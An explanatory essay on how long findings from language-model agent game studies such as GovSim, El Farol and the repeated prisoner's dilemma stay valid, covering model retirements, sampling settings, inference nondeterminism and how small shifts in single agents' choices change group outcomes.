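# How long findings from language-model agent games stay valid: model versions, nondeterminism and reproducibility

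## What an agent game study measures and what can change under it

In an agent game study, language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, choose actions in a game with stated rules and payoffs. Researchers take the games from economics and use them to learn how the models share, compete and coordinate when they act for people. They usually report how the agents behaved, such as how often they cooperated or how long they made a shared resource last. Each result comes from particular models, queried in a particular way at a particular time.

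One example is the Governance of the Commons Simulation, or GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built for *Cooperate or Collapse* to test whether a group of agents could fish a shared lake without emptying it. They tested seven closed models, which outsiders can call but whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) they cannot download, and a set of open-weight models, which anyone can download, store and rerun. The paper gives the price of a run as of April 2024. Fifteen months later Anthropic, the developer of Claude, retired one of the three Claude models tested, and its *Model deprecations* page dates the retirement of the other two to January and April 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set a shutdown date of October 23, 2026 for all four GPT models. The simulation's rules and code are still available, but the developers no longer offer the closed models through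 their standard programming interfaces, and people now build agents on their successors.

### How such a study runs

A language model takes in a text, the prompt, and continues it. It carries nothing over from one call to the next, so the program that runs the game has to supply everything the model should know in every round. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) turned a table of payoffs into rules in ordinary English. They combined the rules, the history of earlier rounds and a question into one prompt, and sent it to the models on both sides. Each model answered with a single token (a word or a piece of one) that named option F or option J. The program then calculated the scores, added them and both choices to the history, and began the next round, for ten rounds in all. The study used neutral letters because a word like "cooperate"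 might itself sway the answer.

Other designs are more elaborate. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) put the rules in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions and comes before the user's text, and the particular turn in the user's message. They asked each question 100 separate times to capture the spread of answers. In GovSim, an agent named John receives the rules, a date, a list of dated memories and the question of how many tons to catch, and is invited to reason step by step first. After the catch, the agents talk in a group chat, and each one then writes down what to remember. Those notes go into later prompts, so what a model writes in January can influence its catch in February. Piatti and colleagues put one twelve-month run at about 680,000 input tokens and 124,000 output tokens.

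A study reports a statistic computed over many such calls. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which an agent cooperates. In the fishery, it is most often the survival rate, the share of runs in which the fish last all twelve months.

### The rules of the three games

The economist Brian Arthur named the El Farol problem after a bar in Santa Fe. In the version that Challet, Marsili and Ottino analyse in *Shedding light on El Farol*, 100 customers decide at the same time, without talking to each other, whether to go to a bar with 60 places. They know only the attendance of past weeks. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) defines the payoffs so that a customer gains from attending an uncrowded bar and loses from attending a crowded one. No forecast can be right for everybody, because if all 100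 customers expect the bar to be uncrowded, they all go and it is crowded.

The minority game is a simplified version of the bar problem in which an odd number of players each pick one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. Researchers introduced it to study how far attendance swings around the capacity, because average attendance is uninformative. Challet and colleagues point out that even agents that choose at random fill the bar correctly on average. If each of 100 customers goes with probability 0.6, mean attendance is 60 without any coordination. Empty seats and overcrowding, which the mean does not show, are measured by the fluctuation, the average of (A − 60)², where A is the attendance on a given evening.

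Studies with language models vary these rules. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) has 20 agents that move around a two-dimensional space, talk to neighbours and must be inside the bar to learn whether it is crowded. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) have ten agents play twenty rounds without messages. The meaning of "full" also differs. Customers in the model of Challet and colleagues still go if they expect exactly 60, whereas the 20-agent bar counts as uncomfortable at exactly 60 per cent. Two El Farol studies may therefore get different results even if they use the same models.

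In the GovSim fishery, five agents share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately and simultaneously choose how much to catch. If they ask for more than the lake contains, the program hands out the fish unit by unit at random until none are left. It then reveals the catches, the agents talk, and the remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it has collapsed and nobody can fish again. A full run lasts twelve months.

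The group can take at most half of the stock without shrinking it. From a full lake that is 50 tons, or 10 per agent, and the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If each agent takes 20, the lake is empty in the first month. At 60 tons the safe total is only 30, so a group that has overfished must then fish less than before to keep the stock from shrinking further.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) used the payoffs below over ten rounds. Each cell gives player A's points, then player B's.

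| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A earns more in a given round by defecting (5 points instead of 3 if B cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if B defects). The same is true for B, yet two players who always defect finish with 10 points each, while two who always cooperate finish with 30 each. If the players know that round ten is the last, standard theory predicts that both will defect in it, because neither can punish the other afterwards. Since nothing they do in round nine can then change what happens in round ten, the same reasoning applies to round nine, and so on back to round one.

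### What can change between two runs

If a second team downloads the code of an agent game study and runs it a year later, the game is identical, but seven other things may differ: the model version, the model an alias points to, the endpoint, the sampling settings, the reasoning effort, a hidden system prompt, and the program around the model.

A model version is a single trained release within a model family. A snapshot is a version under a dated name that the provider says it will not change, such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13, which Piatti and colleagues tested. An alias is an undated name that the provider can switch to a newer version. The two are easy to confuse. In the thread *Deprecation notice* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user objected that the company had listed the alias gpt-4-turbo for shutdown without making clear what would happen to the snapshot behind it. Microsoft announced that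 from January 21, 2025 it would upgrade Azure deployments of gpt-35-turbo version 1106 to version 0125 wherever the customer had chosen automatic updates. A study that used such a deployment in December and again in February would have tested two different versions under the same name.

The endpoint is the address through which a program calls a model. The developer, a cloud host or a reseller may run it. Claude 3 Haiku, another of the GovSim models, left Anthropic's interface on April 20, 2026, but Google Cloud kept it available to existing customers until August 23, according to its *Model deprecations (MaaS)* page. For those four months, whether a researcher could still run the study with this model depended on where they had an account.

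Sampling settings control how the system picks each token from the candidates that the model rates as likely. The best known, temperature, controls how often it picks something other than the most probable token. Akata and colleagues set it to 0, as did Piatti and colleagues, while Ilami and Heydari used 0.7 and Ross and colleagues used 1. A later team may be unable to use the same setting. On Claude 4.7 and later models, Anthropic's interface returns an error when a request sets temperature to anything but the default, so a protocol that specifies temperature 0 cannot run there.

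Reasoning effort, or how much a model reasons before it answers, has become another setting of this kind. Affonso lists Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking as separate players. A setting on one model can also replace another model. OpenAI will shut down the GPT-5 Pro snapshot on December 11, 2026, and recommends replacing it with gpt-6.1-sol, with its reasoning mode set to "pro".

When a researcher or customer uses a model through a finished product, the product's operator puts a hidden system prompt before the user's text and can edit it without telling anyone. Anthropic still offers Claude 3 Opus, one of GovSim's retired models, to paying subscribers of its chat application. But anyone who reran the fishery game there would be testing the model with the application's instructions, which were not part of the original experiment.

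The surrounding program consists of the memory, the chat moderator, the code that extracts a number from the answer, and the services they run on. OpenAI scheduled its Assistants API, which developers used to build agents, for removal on August 26, 2026, and pointed them to two replacement interfaces. Anyone who had built a game on the old service had to rewrite part of the experiment, even if the model stayed the same. Smaller changes can also break an experiment. Recent versions of Anthropic's Python library reject the temperature parameter, so old code that sets it stops with an error.

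### Four questions inside "does it reproduce?"

People who ask whether an agent game study reproduces may have any of four questions in mind, and the answers can differ.

1. Does the same model, given the same prompt and settings, return the same text?
2. Does a rerun of the whole study on the same model give the same statistic, within sampling error?
3. Does the finding hold on a successor of that model?
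4. Does the finding correctly predict the behaviour of the agents now in use?

When Piatti and colleagues write that they "ensure reproducibility" by setting the temperature to zero, they mean that a repeated run should produce the same text. A model that phrases its reasoning differently each time would fail this test, but it may still cooperate in 60 per cent of rounds whenever someone measures it. Exact repetition of a text is also no evidence about any other model.

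Answering the second question requires a margin of error. Piatti and colleagues ran each simulation five times, so the survival rate in a single scenario can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent. If the true rate were 50 per cent, the standard error over five runs would be about 22 percentage points. Two repeats of the whole study could easily differ by 20 or 40 points by chance.

Once a closed model is retired, outsiders can no longer answer the first two questions about it. Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access to models for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the downsides of its retirement policy, though it has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models public again. Researchers can keep using open-weight models. Ilami and Heydari ran their games on a local copy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, and anyone who keeps that file can repeat the test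 years from now.

The answer to the third question depends on which successor is meant. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI recommended gpt-5.6-sol as the replacement for the GPT-5 snapshot of August 2025, but by November it recommended gpt-6.1-sol. The answer also depends on what counts as the finding. A new model will hardly ever reproduce a survival rate exactly, but a comparison, such as whether agents do better when they can talk, may still hold even if every rate in the paper shifts. Ilami and Heydari treat their one model as a controlled test bed and call transfer to other model families "a separate empirical question".

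A reader who wants to rely on a study mostly needs the answer to the fourth question. The agents in use at any moment are a mix of versions from several developers, running under different system prompts and inside different programs. A test on one official successor covers part of that mix, perhaps a small part.

### Shelf life

The fourth question is also the basis for defining how long a finding stays valid. A finding's shelf life is the time from the date of the experiment until its error about the agents in use exceeds a stated tolerance. Let *m* be the published value, *θ(t)* the value the same game would yield with agents drawn from those in use at time *t* after the experiment, and *ε* the tolerance. Shelf life is then the earliest *t* at which |*m* − *θ(t)*| > *ε*.

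In a hypothetical example, a study measures a cooperation rate of 60 per cent, and a reader can accept an error of ten points. If the agents in use cooperate at 55 per cent after six months and at 45 per cent after twelve, the finding expires for that reader between those two dates. It is still valid at twelve months for a reader who can accept an error of twenty points. For the first reader, the finding still counts as expired even if the rate later returns to 60 per cent, because anyone who relied on it in between was misled. When a finding is a comparison, the natural tolerance is the point at which the order reverses.

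Shelf life can be zero if the sampling error of a small study already exceeds the tolerance, or if the tested model was little used on the day of the test. It can also outlast the model, since a retired snapshot may have successors that play the game the same way. The date on a deprecation page therefore shows when outsiders can no longer check a result on the original model, but not whether the result has become wrong. Finding that out requires estimating *θ(t)*, which takes new runs of the game and some knowledge of which models people are using.

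## Why one model gives different answers to the same question

A language model with unchanged weights can answer the same prompt differently for two reasons. The software that runs it usually picks each token partly at random, and the user may be able to adjust how random the pick is. The results of the underlying arithmetic can also vary slightly between calls, which users of a hosted model cannot prevent. Random picking is part of what an agent game study measures, since it determines how often an agent takes its second-best action. Arithmetic differences mostly add noise, although a tiny one can change the rest of a long answer.

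### From scores to a chosen action

For each new token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every entry in a fixed vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, put the typical size of that vocabulary at tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z_i* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

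*p_i* = exp(*z_i* / *T*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j* / *T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A program called the decoder draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then computes new scores for the next position.

Suppose that a customer in the El Farol game has to answer with one token, "go" or "stay", and that the score for "go" is higher by 0.5. If all other tokens have negligible probability, the formula reduces to

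*p*(go) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5 / *T*))

The table shows what follows for 100 copies of this customer who decide independently.

| Temperature | Probability of "go" | Expected attendance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.23 | 60% | 60 |
| 1 | 62% | 62 |
| 0.7 | 67% | 67 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 73 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 99 |
| approaching 0 | 100% | 100 |

At a temperature of exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so decoders take the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding. All 100 customers then go to a bar with 60 places. The model's scores are the same in every row, yet a researcher who tested it at temperature 1 would report attendance close to the bar's capacity, and one who tested it at 0 would report that everybody turned up. In a prisoner's dilemma, if the score for cooperation were the same 0.5 higher, the cooperation rate would be 62 per cent at temperature 1 and 100 per cent at 0.

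The temperature is therefore part of any finding about mixed behaviour. The studies introduced above used temperatures from 0 to 1, but they also used different models and games, so comparing them cannot show how much of a difference in behaviour comes from temperature.

A setting called top-p can also change the mix. It keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. In 2025 Anthropic lowered the default from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models, according to its *Release Notes*. An agent that defects with a probability of 0.8 per cent would defect about once in 125 choices under the old default but never under the new one, because cooperation alone covers more than 99 per cent.

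### What a seed fixes

Computers usually produce random numbers with a formula that gives the same sequence whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed. In the example at temperature 1, the decoder might draw a number between 0 and 1 and answer "go" if the number is below 0.622. If the researcher reuses the seed, the decoder draws the same number and gives the same answer.

Fixing the seed reproduces an answer only if everything else stays the same. Hydari and Iqbal list the model's weights, the full text it receives, the decoding procedure and the numerical details of the computation. If a rounding difference moves the threshold between "go" and "stay" from 0.622 to 0.618 and the random draw is 0.620, the answer changes from "go" to "stay" even with the same seed. The seed also doesn't control the program around the model, where a timeout may trigger a second request or a memory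 search may return different notes.

Even the random draw that picks each token can depend on other users' requests. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes this problem in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. The standard function for drawing tokens does not reliably repeat its results when the server handles several requests together. The developers replaced it with one that derives its random numbers directly from the seed, so the same input and seed always give the same token, even above temperature 0.

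In a group game, each agent needs its own seed. If all 100 customers receive identical prompts and seeds, they all get the same random draw, so either all of them go or all of them stay. The group then behaves as if the temperature were zero, even though its members were supposed to vary in their choices.

Closed models offer a weaker guarantee. OpenAI has provided a seed setting and a "system fingerprint", a label that helps users notice changes in the serving setup. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that even with these, the company promises only "mostly consistent" output.

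### Why temperature zero still varies

Hosted models often produce different text from the same prompt even at temperature 0, where there is no random draw. The differences come from the way computers add numbers.

A computer stores most numbers to a limited number of digits and rounds after each step. With three digits, 1,230 + 4 = 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 leaves the total at 1,230. If the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. A model computes its scores through long chains of such sums, so adding in a different order can change their last digits.

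Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports that the operations that compute a language model's scores hardly ever add results in order of arrival. A graphics chip (GPU) that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times returns identical bits every time. For language models, the paper therefore rejects a common explanation for the changing order, which is that the GPU's many processors finish at unpredictable times and whichever finishes first adds its part first.

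The lab attributes the variation mainly to batching. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up their sums according to the size of that batch. Each processor can work through a whole sum alone when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some processors idle. The kernel therefore splits each sum in a small batch among several processors and combines the parts, which changes the order of addition. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would return the same answers, but a user cannot control what others send. Ordinary kernels lack batch invariance, the property that a request's output does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it.

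To measure the effect, the lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with answers of 1,000 tokens. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same.

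Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then repeated them under a load of six requests per second and compared the texts. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference. A change at any single token is therefore rare, but an answer of several hundred tokens has many chances for one. After the first difference, almost nothing matched for most requests, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones.

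### Deterministic serving and its cost

One remedy is to write kernels that always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each from Qwen3-8B on one GPU. The ordinary server took 26 seconds. A first version with these kernels took 55 seconds, and one with a better attention kernel took 42, which is 61.5 per cent longer than the ordinary server. The SGLang developers built on the lab's kernels and reduced the average slowdown to 34 per cent. In their tests of the same model, ordinary serving produced up to 18 distinct outputs in 50 trials, while the deterministic mode produced only one.

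Gond and colleagues measured how much SGLang's deterministic mode slows a server with mixed traffic. With eleven requests in progress, the server generated 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven required a repeatable answer, deterministic mode ran the whole batch through the slower kernels, including the ten requests that did not require one, and output fell to 415 tokens per second.

Their alternative, LLM-42, uses a method called decode-verify-rollback. The server first generates a run of tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, then recomputes them in a block of fixed size so that the order of addition is always the same. If the two versions agree, the server releases the tokens. If they differ, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the recomputed one, discards the rest and continues from there. The server checks only requests that need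 repeatable output. In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second, within 3 per cent of ordinary serving. When every request needed repeatable output, the server had to regenerate at most 11 per cent of the tokens.

Repeatable output is thus technically possible, and the overhead has fallen since September 2025. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can switch on a deterministic mode. With a closed model, the provider would have to offer it, and Gond and colleagues suggest that the overhead may explain why deterministic serving is still mostly limited to debugging and verification. Thinking Machines Lab notes that even with deterministic serving, a different GPU or a different version of the software library can return different values. To repeat a game exactly years later, a team would have to keep the software and the type of chip as well as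 the weights.

### How much answers vary in measurements

*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) was an early systematic measurement of how much a model's answers vary between identical runs. It tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, running each set ten times at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. On some sets, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 per cent between the best and worst runs.

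The wording varied much more than the answers. On a navigation task, GPT-4o gave the same text all ten times for 46 per cent of the questions, but the same answer all ten times for 99.6 per cent. On college mathematics, no question got ten identical texts, and only half got ten identical answers. Longer outputs varied more in both wording and answers. When the team ran Llama-3-8B on its own GPUs without the optimisations that commercial servers use, the results repeated exactly, which fits the explanation that Thinking Machines Lab gave a year later. The models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The difference between wording and answers is more likely to last, because many different texts can express the same answer.

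In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much the probabilities a model assigns to tokens vary between runs. They ran four open-weight models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of GPU, processed each test question in a batch with 1, 3, 7 or 15 others, and repeated every configuration 50 times. Most probabilities barely changed, because most tokens are almost certain or almost impossible. Those between about 0.2 and 0.8 changed most, and they changed more in larger batches. The results differed little between models, between GPUs, or between four versions of Google's Gemma 3 that ranged from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

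Rounding differences change mid-range token probabilities more than those near 0 or 1 because of the softmax, which converts the model's scores into probabilities. Fu and colleagues found rounding differences of similar size in the scores at all levels of probability. With two candidate tokens, a small change *d* in the difference between their scores moves a probability *p* by roughly *p*(1 − *p*)*d*. If *d* is 0.05, a probability of 0.62 moves by about 1.2 percentage points, and one of 0.99 moves by about 0.05 percentage points.

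They conclude that these shifts can substantially affect text generated above temperature 0. The effect on a cooperation rate is probably small. A shift of one percentage point changes about one choice in a hundred, whereas a rate of 62 per cent measured over 100 independent choices has a standard error of almost five points from random sampling alone. If the shifts go up as often as down, the average rate does not change. At temperature 0, a rounding difference matters only when two tokens are almost tied, but it then reverses the choice. Near an even split, a shift of five percentage points corresponds to a change of about 0.2 in the score difference, so the El Farol customer with a lead of 0.5 for "go" would usually still go.

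Deliberate sampling has larger effects, which vary by model. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each question in a general-knowledge test ten times at three temperatures. They counted an answer as consistent if the model chose the same letter at least nine times.

| Model | Measure | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | consistent answers | 53% | 25% | 11% |
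| Llama-3-8B | average accuracy | 59% | 52% | 43% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | consistent answers | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | average accuracy | 80.5% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

Changing the temperature shifted the small model's overall result by 16 points but had no effect on the larger model's, which is what the formula predicts for a model that gives one answer a probability close to 1. At any one temperature, however, the small model's overall accuracy was steady. Its standard deviation across the ten runs at temperature 1 was 0.6 points, although the model answered only one question in nine consistently. A statistic over many separate questions can thus repeat well even when the individual answers vary. Rounds of a game are not separate, because each choice becomes part of the history that the agents see next.

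### Near-even choices and written reasoning

These measurements all used general prompts or exam questions. Whether they carry over to games depends on how evenly a model's probability is divided between the available actions, which a published cooperation rate does not show. An agent that cooperates in 60 per cent of rounds may have a 0.6 probability of cooperating in every round, or it may cooperate almost certainly after some histories of play and defect almost certainly after others. Changing the temperature would strongly affect the first agent's choices but hardly affect the second's.

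We might expect near-even choices in the El Farol game because, if every customer uses the same rule, attendance can average 60 only if each goes with a probability of 0.6, which is inside the sensitive range. But a language model need not have a probability near 0.6, and the tested models may be far from it. In designs like that of Akata and colleagues, where the model names option F or J in a single token, anyone with an open-weight model can read the two probabilities directly.

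When an agent reasons in writing before it chooses, as in GovSim, its choice can vary between runs even if the reasoning in each run makes the final token nearly certain. In one run the agent may write that the bar will probably be empty, after which "go" may have a probability of 0.99, while in another it may write that the bar will be full, after which "stay" may be just as likely. The overall probability of going is the sum, over all possible reasoning texts *r*, of *p*(*r*) × *p*(go | *r*), where *p*(*r*) is the probability that the agent writes *r* and *p*(go | *r*) is the probability that it then chooses to go.

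Lowering the temperature can reverse a result. Suppose an agent's reasoning can open in three ways, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 at temperature 1, and that the first always ends in "stay" and the other two in "go". The agent goes 60 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and 53 per cent of the time at 0.5. At 0 it always takes the most probable opening, so it always stays. A single run at temperature 0 would therefore show the opposite of what this agent usually does at temperature 1.

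Reasoning also gives rounding differences more chances to change the text. In the Feynman experiment, all 1,000 runs began with the same token, but by token 1,000 at least 922 of the texts differed from the most common one. It is uncertain how many such differences would change the chosen action. Both teams' tests of Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct hint that answers vary more when the model writes more. Pinhanez and colleagues made it give the letter first and cut it off after three tokens, and it answered at least 98 per cent of the questions consistently at every temperature. Atil and colleagues let it write more, and at temperature 0 it gave the same answer all ten times for only 7 per cent of the college mathematics questions. But the tests also used different questions, and Atil and colleagues used a hosted service and required all ten answers to match.

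Fu and colleagues propose that researchers could estimate a model's sensitivity from the token probabilities of a single run instead of repeating it many times. This check is sensible and takes little compute when the game answer is a single token. If the agent reasons before answering, however, researchers would have to examine every token of the reasoning, and one run still would not show which answers different reasoning would have produced. Repeating the complete answer is therefore safer.

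In a game of several rounds, a different answer in one round also changes the prompts in the next. If John catches 10 tons in January in one run and 12 in another, the February prompts contain different histories, so the agents in the two runs are no longer given the same question. How far such a change spreads depends on the game's rules and the other agents.

### Which settings users still control

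Anthropic has removed users' control over sampling in stages. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, users could set temperature and top-p together. Starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5, they could set only one of the two, according to Anthropic's guide to the Claude 4.5 models. They can set neither with Claude Opus 4.7, which AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* lists as launched on April 16, 2026.

Endpoints differ in how they handle an old request that still sets its own temperature. Anthropic's interface rejects it, as described earlier. The same change broke Opus 4.7 for some users of the programming tool Cursor, which was still sending a temperature to the model through Amazon's Bedrock service, as the company confirmed in Cursor's *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*. The reseller OpenRouter instead ignores temperature, top-p and a related setting, top-k, according to its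 *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. A researcher who runs old code through OpenRouter with temperature 0 thus gets normal-looking results and no warning, and their paper would report a temperature of 0 for an experiment that ran at the model's default.

Researchers can no longer isolate the effect of temperature on these models. But everyone else who builds agents on them has to use the default temperature too, so a game played at the default represents those agents better than one played at temperature 0 on an older model.

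Reasoning effort has become the setting that researchers can vary, within limits. AWS reports that Opus 4.7 accepts only "adaptive" thinking, in which the model adjusts the amount of reasoning to the task, and that requests for a fixed reasoning budget fail. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 users can switch thinking off only at "high" effort or below, so researchers cannot compare the model with and without thinking at the two higher levels, "xhigh" and "max". Affonso's decision to enter Gemini 2.5 Flash and its thinking version as separate players makes sense, because a cooperation rate measured without reasoning cannot be assumed to hold with it. Reasoning may make answers more consistent by leading most runs to the same conclusion, or less consistent by giving them more ways to diverge.

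### Variation as part of the result

Thinking Machines Lab treats differences between answers to identical requests as a fault that engineers should repair. Joshi and colleagues disagree, arguing that a language model represents a distribution over possible answers and that deterministic inference hides nearly all of it by giving one fixed answer per prompt. In their experiments, models that looked reliable when tested once per prompt failed a substantial share of the time when the researchers sampled repeatedly and varied the wording. Rare but dangerous answers also tended to appear only in repeated samples.

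Reproducibility can refer to three different goals. Bitwise determinism means that every run returns the same text. Distributional reproducibility means that individual answers may differ, but each kind of answer occurs at the same rate. Semantic stability means that the meaning or outcome stays the same even if the wording changes. Reproducing a cooperation rate requires only distributional reproducibility.

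Joshi and colleagues make a strong case against testing a model only once at temperature 0, but a weaker one against deterministic serving, because a server can repeat its arithmetic exactly and still sample at random. With SGLang's seeded sampling, a team could run the El Farol game at temperature 1 with 100 different seeds, report the full spread of attendance, and let others reproduce every run. Joshi and colleagues themselves accept that exact repetition is valuable for debugging and for some scientific audits.

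For agent games, the more common problem is that repeated runs at temperature 0 can be mistaken for a random sample of the model's behaviour. GovSim's five runs per scenario differed only through rounding on the servers and whatever chance the simulation introduced. Five identical outcomes would show that the most probable path was stable, but not how often the same agents would empty the lake at the default temperature. The usual error formulas are also unreliable here. Atil and colleagues ran two of their less stable combinations 20 times each at temperature 0 and found that the accuracy scores were far from normally distributed. They encourage researchers to report the highest and lowest scores across runs, because this instability makes a single score less trustworthy. A game study can do the same for its survival or cooperation rates and publish the outcome of every run, so that a later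 team can tell whether its own result falls outside the original spread.

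## How small changes in single choices alter group outcomes

When a new model version changes how one agent answers one prompt, the effect on the group may be much larger than that change or close to zero, depending on the game. In the bar problem, the effect depends on the probability *p* that a customer goes, the correlation *r* between different customers' choices on the same night, and the strength *k* of their reaction to last week's attendance. In the fishery, it depends mainly on whether the total catch exceeds what the lake can replace. The calculations below illustrate this with invented values, not measurements of any model.

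### Overload when customers choose independently

Suppose that 100 customers decide independently, that each goes with the same probability *p*, and that the bar has 60 places. Attendance *A* then follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of overload is

P(*A* > 60) = 1 − Σ (100 choose *a*) *p*^*a* (1 − *p*)^(100−*a*)

where the sum runs from *a* = 0 to 60. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, use the general form of this formula as a baseline for groups of three or four language-model agents.

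| Probability of going | Mean attendance | Probability of overload |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 55 | 13% |
| 0.60 | 60 | 46% |
| 0.65 | 65 | 83% |

Suppose one model version goes to the bar with probability 0.55 and its successor with probability 0.65. A test of single agents that asked each version 100 times could easily miss this ten-point difference, because the standard error on the difference would be about seven points. In the group game, though, the same difference changes the bar from usually comfortable to usually overcrowded.

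The effect is this strong because a shift of ten customers is about twice the standard deviation of attendance. The effect grows with group size. With five customers and three places, the same change in *p* raises the probability of overload from 26 to 43 per cent. With 1,000 customers and 600 places, the probability rises from below 0.1 to above 99.9 per cent. The shift has almost no effect when expected attendance is far from capacity. If *p* rises from 0.30 to 0.40 in the group of 100, overload remains rarer than one night in 10,000.

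A minor change to a prompt can shift agents' choices by ten points. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents in a prisoner's dilemma the same persona in different formats, such as prose or a table. Changing the format moved gpt-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 points, but the same change moved another model's rate by only 1 point.

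### Copies that move together

If customers' choices are correlated, the variance of attendance is

Var(*A*) = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

where *N* is the number of customers and every pair has the same correlation *r*. The formula adds up the variances of 100 single choices and the covariances between them. Each customer has 99 others to be correlated with, so even a small *r* matters. At *p* = 0.55 and *r* = 0.1, the variance is 24.75 × 10.9, or about 270, and the standard deviation rises from 5 to 16. Mean attendance is still 55. If attendance is roughly bell-shaped, the probability of overload rises from 13 to about 37 per cent.

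| Probability of going | Overload at *r* = 0 | Overload at *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 13% | 37% |
| 0.60 | 46% | 49% |
| 0.65 | 83% | 61% |

Correlation therefore makes overcrowding more frequent if attendance is usually below capacity and less frequent if it is usually above. If attendance averages exactly 60, correlation hardly affects how often the bar is overcrowded, but it makes the overcrowded nights much more crowded. More than 80 customers turn up on about one night in ten, which almost never happens if they choose independently.

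Correlation between agents' choices cannot fully explain the frequent overloads in Mori and Johnson's experiments, although they offer it as the explanation. With four agents and two places, their larger models overloaded the system in 72.5 per cent of rounds. An overload takes at least three agents, so average demand must have been at least 3 × 0.725, or about 2.2, which is above capacity whatever the correlation. In another experiment, three agents with an "optimist" prompt competed for one place and overloaded it in 89 per cent of rounds because they asked for it too often, although their choices were almost uncorrelated.

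If 100 copies of one model receive the same prompt and the decoder samples separately for each, they all have the same probability of going to the bar but choose independently. For this reason, Mori and Johnson consider a shared random policy safe. Problems arise when all the copies read the same attendance history and reason about it in the same way. After two quiet weeks, they may all conclude that the bar will be quiet again, which raises the probability of going for every copy at the same time.

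Suppose this shared probability is 0.40 in half of all weeks and 0.70 in the other half. The average, *p*, is 0.55, and the correlation across weeks, *r*, is the variance of the shared probability divided by *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.0225 / 0.2475 = 0.09. The bar is overcrowded in nearly every week at 0.70 and almost never at 0.40, which makes about 49 per cent of weeks overall. The bell-shaped estimate for the same *p* and *r* is 36 per cent. Two groups can therefore have the same *p* and *r* but differ in how often they overcrowd the bar.

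In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city or a colour, to measure how similarly copies of the same model answer. With no incentive to match, two copies of a model gave the same answer 58 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for two people. When the instructions rewarded different answers, two copies still matched 27 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for two different models and 4 per cent for two people.

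These agreement rates are not values of *r*, because two customers who each go with a fixed probability of 0.9 agree 82 per cent of the time even if their choices are independent. The experiment shows that copies tend to favour the same option, and in a repeated game that option can change with the history. When copies should have differed, they matched between 11 and 93 per cent of the time across the 16 models, so replacing a model could plausibly change *r* a great deal.

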